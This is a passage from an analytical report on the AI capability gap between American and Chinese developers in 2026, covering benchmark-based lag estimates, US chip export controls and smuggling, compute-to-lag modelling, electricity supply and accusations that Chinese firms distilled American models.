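| Lag by matching | 7.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Lag by matching, across the score's error range | about 5 to 11 months | about 3 to 7 months |
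| Gap to the best American model | 9.4 points (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.2 points (Claude Fable 5) |
| Lag at 14 points a year | 8 months | 4.4 months |

The two columns use different editions of Epoch AI's data. Scores shift as new benchmark results come in, and in the later edition V3.2 is only 6.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which lowers the second method's estimate of its lag from 8 months to less than 6. K3 was probably closer to the frontier than V3.2 had been, but this is uncertain because the error ranges for the two estimates, 4.4 and 7.5 months, overlap.

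Epoch AI used a version of the matching method to calculate the average lag of seven months since 2023. For each day, it works out how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. The average uses data up to December 2025, so it does not include K3.

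A daily count also gives a longer average than a count made only on the days when new Chinese models come out, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot released it. By the end of August, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had passed it, and the lag had grown to almost six months.

In another analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, so this is nearly the same comparison as Chinese models against American ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be worth almost seven months, so the size of the gap still depends heavily on whether one measures it in months or in points.

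### Why the measures disagree

The smallest estimates of the American lead are usually percentages. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The number comes from head-to-head ratings. People type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A formula much like the one for ranking chess players turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

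The 2.7 percent was a difference of 39 points between ratings of roughly 1,450. But a rating scale has no natural zero. If the organisers took 1,000 points off every model's rating, the models would win and lose exactly as often as before, and the same 39 points would become a gap of almost 9 percent. The only meaningful part is the difference:

chance that the American model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56 percent.

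The American model would thus win about 56 out of 100 votes, excluding ties. That is a small but real advantage on everyday requests. Such votes are less useful for comparing models on hard problems, since few voters can tell which of two long proofs is correct.

A percentage of an ECI score would be just as misleading. K3's 157.3 is about 3 percent lower than Fable 5's 162.5, yet the gap amounted to a lag of more than four months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October 2026 article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. A reader who doesn't know the scale can't tell whether that means three weeks or half a year.

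Another popular measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. K3 ranked third on it in July, and scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half, much shorter than the ECI lag. Artificial Analysis decides how much each benchmark counts, and at the time K3's strengths, agentic tasks and short programming problems, made up 58 percent of the total. The index is a good guide for a company choosing a model for office work or programming, but it is less useful for judging who leads in AI overall.

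Government testers are interested in dangerous abilities, and these happen to be where Chinese models have often done worst. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model in November 2025, shows how much the choice of subject matters. The scores below are percentages:

| Benchmark | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 91.8 |
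| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 73.5 |

GPT-5 was three months old at the time. Taken alone, the first two rows suggest that China had caught up, while the last row suggests a very large gap. The rows differ partly because both models scored near the maximum on general knowledge, which left little room for a gap on that benchmark.

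Chinese models do not always look worse on hacking tests, though. AISI's post on open-weight models reports results from 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from problems for people with some technical background to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. The institute estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025.

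Even for a single model, the measured gap can vary considerably between tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was five months behind on the short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best American model at hacking even when it was new. On the ECI, the first American model to match V4-Pro was GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier.

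K3 was much stronger than V4-Pro, but recent American advances had made such comparisons difficult by the time it came out. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. The institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months compares Chinese models with American ones from before those advances, and it warned that it could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. K3 did not reach the last stage on ExploitBench, which suggests that Moonshot had not matched them three months later.

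The ECI is the best of these measures for general capability because it uses the most evidence and adjusts for difficulty. It puts K3 three to seven months behind American models. The head-to-head ratings and the Artificial Analysis index are closer to what an ordinary customer would notice, which is a smaller gap. The ExploitBench result matters most to a government worried about cyberattacks, and in July it showed a clear American lead.

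### Models that developers hold back

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. American developers also have models that they have not released or that they offer only to selected partners, and outsiders cannot benchmark these in the usual way. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had had access to a version since 24 February. Few outsiders had access, so estimating the model's ECI score required converting Anthropic's internal measurements. scaling01 estimated a score of about 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

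This hardly changes K3's lag by the matching method. If Anthropic already had a model at that level on 24 February, an American developer had passed K3's score nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would be about 4.7 months instead of 4.4. Moonshot presumably also had K3 for a while before releasing it, which would offset some of that increase. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models perhaps a month longer than Chinese ones before release.

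Hidden models can make a much bigger difference to the gap in points. When K3 came out, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos 5, the more capable relative of Fable 5. Suppose the best model inside an American company was a hypothetical 3 points better than Fable 5. K3 would then have been just over 8 points behind, or about 7 months at 14 points a year. That fairly small unseen advantage would add more than half to the measured lag.

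Release delays have a similar effect. If an American developer finishes a model and waits two months for safety tests or government approval, a Chinese developer that matches it will appear to have taken two months less than it really did. Such delays were a serious possibility in the summer of 2026, after the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close partly because American companies were holding back their next models.

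Later rankings gave some support to this suspicion. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Ordinary progress could explain some of the fall, as two months is a long time in this field. In the same article, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, called the gap "narrow and fragile".

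The matching method measures the lag by finding when American developers were where Chinese developers are now. Another way is to forecast when Chinese developers will reach today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and a trend line for all Chinese developers gave 11 months. Both figures are longer than K3's lag because they assume that Chinese models improve more slowly than the leading American ones have. They also rest on a straight line fitted to only a few years of data.

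Outsiders are more likely to miss a success in AI than a failure, whereas in the space race they were most likely to miss Soviet failures. They can measure both countries' public models within days of release, and far better than the CIA could measure a Soviet Moon rocket. But they know much less about the models that companies use only internally, which may be the most important ones in a contest where AI speeds up AI research.

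### The position at the end of 2026

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and Moonshot has since published its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out programming tasks on a computer, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

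Independent testing supported the claim that K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier, at least in practical work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 on the firm's index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. It was less efficient than many rivals, producing 150 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 87 million for a typical comparable model.

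Hacking tests may now be a worse guide to Moonshot's general progress than they were in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. If so, a low score on a test like ExploitBench would partly reflect a safety decision, and converting that score into months of lag would overstate how far Chinese models trail American ones.

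By then, DeepSeek was no longer the leading Chinese developer. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had overtaken several models on the Artificial Analysis index, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, from October, and one from the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek's best ECI score is 155.2, for the August version of V4 Pro, which was about six months behind the first American model to score as high.

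In early December a third company, Shanghai-based MiniMax, caught up with Moonshot when it launched M4, a model about the same size as K3, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with K3.1 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). MiniMax's previous model, M3, scores 19 on the same index.

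K3.1 Pro scored lower in December than the 55 it scored in October, although the model had not become worse. Artificial Analysis had evidently made its index harder, as testing firms have to do when models get close to the top score. Comparing the two scores would therefore wrongly suggest that Chinese AI had gone backwards.

MiniMax's own figures are a better sign of where M4 stands. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's technical report, lists M4 as the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks, with K3.1 Pro ahead on the other three. M4 does much worse against Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. It scores 33.0 to Fable's 48.8 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a test of work on whole software projects, and 44.0 to 73.3 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. Some of the report's other comparisons are uneven. For example, one of MiniMax's own models graded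 two finance benchmarks. But MiniMax has little reason to exaggerate its losses. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, would not promise that even the next version, M4.1, would beat Claude Opus 5.5.

Ahmed (2026) gave the longest recent estimate in the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a 27 November analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, writing that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". Ahmed blamed chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation. Because the estimate is an upper limit on a possible future lag, it should not replace a measured one. Nine months would still be within the range that Epoch AI has found since 2023, and close to scaling01's forecast for Moonshot.

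Epoch AI's published data run only to August and include no scores for K3.1 Pro or M4, so there is no reliable figure in months for the gap in December 2026. K3 was about four and a half months behind when it came out, and K3.1 Pro then came very close to American models on practical tasks. Fable 5.2 has since moved the American frontier forward. A reasonable estimate of the gap in general capability is about six months, give or take two or three. The gap is probably larger in hacking and smaller in routine office work. The estimate excludes anything American companies have not released.

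## American chip export controls and how long the lead can last

The United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, but neither superpower needed the other's factories to reach the Moon. Chinese AI developers depend much more on foreign suppliers. They have trained most of their best models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made by Taiwan's TSMC on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and since October 2022 it has used this authority to limit what China can buy.

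### From the October 2022 rule to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that they covered advanced chips and equipment for making them. The limits applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

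In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of communication speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

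Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly, but its memory is larger and a little faster than the H100's. Memory speed is important when a model generates an answer, because the chip must reread the model's active parameters for each new token and often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for pretraining but good for running models. It became more valuable once developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates millions of long answers.

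The Biden administration added limits on exports of high-speed memory in December 2024. A month later, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chip sales to much of the world and covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

Trump changed his policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, which left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Trump reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December he approved the H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20. It is as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

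BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions for these sales in January. Officials review each application separately, instead of refusing nearly all of them, if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000. That excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score about 36,000. A seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

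In January 2026 the Chinese government itself then ordered a halt to H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to, according to *From Chips to LLMs*, an article by Kumar and Sahu for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

Beijing had plausible reasons to refuse chips that its companies wanted. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, needs sales revenue to improve its hardware and software, and companies with H200s have less reason to buy from it. Washington had also changed its policy on H20 exports twice in four months, so Chinese developers that relied on American chips could not be sure of getting more.

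The refusal meant forgoing up to 750,000 H200 chips, since Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. Kumar and Sahu call the clearance a marginal concession compared with American investment, but by their figures, 750,000 chips would be more than half as many as Meta had at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies can also get American chips without permission. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China through a front company. Two months later, prosecutors in Taiwan searched 12 places and detained three people in a related investigation. A server with eight leading Nvidia chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips.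 Over about a year, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties for semiconductor smuggling, about a sixth of the value of the servers in the American case.

Chinese developers can rent advanced chips abroad more easily than they can smuggle them in. A developer can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, train a model there and download the finished file without the chips ever entering China. Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them, which left a gap that *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) calls a loophole. BIS had tried to narrow it on 31 May by confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but that guidance did not clearly cover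 Chinese companies that rented chips from a foreign owner.

White House officials accused Moonshot in July of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. If someone smuggled the chips to Thailand or sold them to a Moonshot subsidiary without a licence, the sale broke American law. If a Thai company bought them legally and rented them out, the arrangement might have been lawful at the time. Either way, the best Chinese model of the summer would have depended on American hardware, which supports the view that China still needs it.

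BIS restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, just before that month's summit between Trump and Xi. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. In 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 in 2024. The threshold is therefore too low to allow a frontier training run without a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

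Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan that it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written.

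Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count as one for the 12-million threshold. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. Those chips would be almost useless for training one huge model, which needs all its chips to exchange data constantly, but good for answering customers' questions or running small experiments. The law firm also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which could matter if the government tries to punish those rentals.

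Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did "believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the controls. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of helping Chinese customers get Nvidia chips, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (AP, 2026).

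Republicans and Democrats were almost equally hostile. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

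### What a chip limit does to a training run

A developer with slower chips can still train a large model, but needs more of them. The number is

chips = total operations ÷ (seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, on chips that achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. With H100s, this gives

10²⁶ ÷ (7.78 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 32,500 chips.

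| Chip | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 14,300 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 32,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 500 | about 64,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 217,000 |

Huawei advertises the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The table assumes it runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, which is the ratio for Nvidia's chips. By these figures, a B200 is four and a half times as fast as an Ascend 950, while Kumar and Sahu put the Blackwell advantage at about three times.

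The H20's low price only partly makes up for its low speed. At about $12,000 each, 217,000 H20s would cost $2.6 billion, compared with about $1 billion for 32,500 H100s at $30,000 each. The larger cluster would also be harder to run. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, which Kumar and Sahu report can take up to half of the chips' time on a large model. If slow connections cut the chips' actual speed from 40 to 20 percent of their peak, the developer needs twice as many chips.

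### How much computing a frontier model needs

The figure of 10²⁶ is realistic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

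Stopping Chinese developers from training any strong models would be difficult. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs fewer than half the H200s that Washington was willing to sell to each approved Chinese company, and the servers in the Super Micro case would have been enough for one. The number of chips needed also falls every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient annually, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 5,400 H100s after one year and 900 after two. The 900 chips would provide little more computing than a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

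A Chinese developer with 32,500 H100s would still need methods as good as Anthropic's to reproduce Claude. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. His figure is a strong argument for guarding research secrets as well as chips.

The final training run is also only part of a developer's chip use. Researchers need many more chips for experiments, most of which fail, and the company needs chips to serve its customers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The controls are much more likely to slow Chinese developers by limiting experiments and customer use than by making any one training run impossible.

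### From a shortage of chips to a lag

A simple model shows how a shortage of computing power becomes a delay. Suppose that algorithms become six times more efficient each year, about the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that developers in both countries share the improvements immediately. A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model once better algorithms have made up the missing factor of four:

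6^lag = 4, so lag = ln 4 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months.

The result depends on both numbers. This table gives the lag in months:

| Leader's advantage in computing | Algorithms improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 to 1 | 25 | 15 | 11 |

A constant advantage in computing power produces a constant lag. To double the lag from nine months to more than eighteen, the leader would need sixteen times the rival's computing power instead of four. Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, would require 6 to 36 times the rival's computing power.

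Nobody knows the real ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, or roughly five to one. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, though, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose theirs. A count by location also misses whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. But a national total could exaggerate China's ability to train a single model, because dozens of companies divide it up and training depends on how much computing power the best-equipped developer has.

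The model leaves out growth in computing power itself. If both countries also tripled their computing power every year, the rival would catch up through more chips as well as better algorithms, and the lag would be

ln 4 ÷ ln (6 × 3) ≈ 0.48 years, or just under six months.

That is close to the current estimate of about six months, but with inputs this uncertain the agreement could easily be luck.

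The assumption that everyone shares new algorithms immediately is also wrong. American developers keep many of their methods private, and their larger supply of chips may help them find better ones. Some improvements only help with very large models, which a developer short of chips cannot train. These factors would lengthen the lag, while smuggling chips and training on the outputs of American models would shorten it. The lag model also covers only reaching a certain capability, not how many people a developer can then serve.

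### Evidence that the controls hurt

Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had little reason to exaggerate the effect of a policy aimed at weakening companies like his. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it acknowledged that the model still trailed the best closed models in broad knowledge. A shortage of computing power would tend to produce this weakness, because a model's knowledge of obscure facts depends mainly on how many parameters it has and how much text it is trained on.

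Moonshot has suspended new subscriptions, which suggests that it did not have enough chips to serve more customers. American developers have also had to ration popular models, which weakens this evidence.

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, but xAI's Colossus 2 data centre alone has about 555,000 Blackwell chips, according to Kumar and Sahu. If all of them ran together at 40 percent of the B200's peak speed, they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over two days.

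China's bottleneck is chip manufacturing. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines. China has never been able to buy them. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, uses older machines whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long, and gets finer lines by printing a layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the ones before it. SMIC can make chips this way with what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process, but on its next process, 5-nanometre, only about 20 percent of the chips work.

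### Evidence that developers are getting around them

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese company can now train a good model entirely on Chinese chips. It doesn't prove that the chips were as cheap or as easy to use as Nvidia's.

Before V4's launch, DeepSeek's engineers worked with Huawei's to make the model run well on the Ascend 950, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted it to their products on the day of release. Kumar and Sahu consider this a turning point, though they also cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Running a model is easier to move to Chinese hardware than training one, because fewer chips have to work together. Running models may also take up most of a successful company's chips, so moving that work would free scarce Nvidia chips for training.

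Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards ways of using less computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. They also studied forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make to build on it. Around major American policy decisions, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project a week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

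The difference is small, at one extra fork per project about every eight weeks. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls and set off a worldwide rush into language models, so Chinese developers would probably have become more active even without any American policy. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association. Efficient methods do not favour China for long, because American developers can use the same published methods on more chips.

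### Electricity and data centres

The United States has a shortage of the electricity needed to run AI chips, while China does not. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 32,500 of them need around 45 megawatts. A million need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor supplies.

American data centres are projected to use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, an average of roughly 49 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects Chinese data centres to use about 280 terawatt-hours, or 32 gigawatts. China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, but most of it was solar and wind, which run well below full capacity on average. A reasonable guess is that the new capacity will produce about 100 gigawatts averaged over a year. That is twice what all American data centres are expected to need in 2030, although Chinese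 factories, homes and cars will use most of it.

Kyle Chan said in the Brookings podcast that American companies might spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and other computing infrastructure in 2027. In the same discussion, David Edelman warned that developers had announced far more projects than they were on course to complete. Developers face long waits for a grid connection and opposition from many local communities. Some generate their own power, as SpaceX does with natural gas at the Colossus data centres, where Anthropic rents computing capacity.

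China's plentiful electricity also makes its weaker chips more useful. Huawei's large systems need roughly twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same amount of computation, which is a serious drawback in Virginia but less of one in Inner Mongolia. But electricity cannot replace chips that SMIC is unable to make. For the next few years, Chinese developers are more likely to run short of chips than of power, while the reverse is likely for American developers.

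### Whether the gap will widen or close

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the controls to work if the government enforces them. He argued in the CFR interview that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the data-centre chips that can run it come from American companies. Cutting off both sales and rentals of these chips would therefore make it harder for Chinese developers to train models and serve them abroad.

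On this view, the American lead grows over time. Nvidia releases much faster chips every year or two, while SMIC struggles to improve without ASML's best machines. In the simple model, each doubling of the American advantage in computing adds about four and a half months to the lag. The effect could be greater if AI takes over more AI research.

Others think the controls will eventually help China by creating a market for Chinese chips. China met 41 percent of its demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2020, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent. Once Chinese companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to American ones, and the United States would then have lost both the sales and the ability to threaten a cutoff.

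The Chinese government wanted China to make most of its own chips long before the US controls of 2022, and had set that goal in a 2015 industrial plan. The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's better products and now had a good reason to help Huawei improve. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 had the same effect, so Washington is responsible for only part of the shift.

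Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese developers now while giving Beijing a stronger incentive to become self-reliant later. This is the most convincing reading of the evidence so far. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei is well placed to know whether China can make enough good chips before the delay does serious harm.

The total computing power of the working chips that Chinese factories produce each year will be a much better guide to the American lead than market share. Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia sold nothing in China, even if Huawei made no more chips than before. The Chinese total is most useful when compared with Nvidia's output. If it grows faster, the American advantage will shrink. Another telling sign would be if DeepSeek or Moonshot pretrained its best model entirely on Chinese chips and stayed within six months of the frontier.

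The remote-access rule should provide an earlier test. Chinese developers will lose much of their legal access to rented chips after February 2027, and models they begin training then should appear later that year. A lag of nine months or more by the end of 2027 would suggest the controls were working, although faster American progress or less copying could also lengthen the lag. If the lag is still about six months, Chinese developers have found enough chips elsewhere or learned to manage with fewer.

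## The dispute over distillation of American models

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can avoid some of the work of training a model by using a stronger model's answers as training data, a method called distillation. American companies and officials accuse most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are only about six months behind, that gap is a poor measure of what Chinese developers could do on their own.

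### How distillation works

A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to write the same answers. This is next-token prediction again, as in pretraining, and the training algorithm tries to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. The loss would be zero if the student were certain of every token the teacher wrote.

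Developers routinely distill their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, scored 47 percent.

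A student can pick up the teacher's style, way of working through problems and skill at the kinds of task the developer asked about. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, also describes less direct forms of help. The teacher can invent practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading may be especially valuable because a strong model can check tasks such as writing, for which R1's researchers had no reliable checker.

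Distillation can't replace broad pretraining, since a model that knows little mathematics won't learn much from a long proof. It also doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's architecture, training software or data centres. Abilities that never appear in the teacher's answers are hard to pass on too. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could help a model gain dangerous skills in biology and hacking even when the answers contained little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

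### The American accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil American models, according to testimony by Mahmood. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the company behind it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

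Its figures were far higher in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
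| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as coming from their own models.

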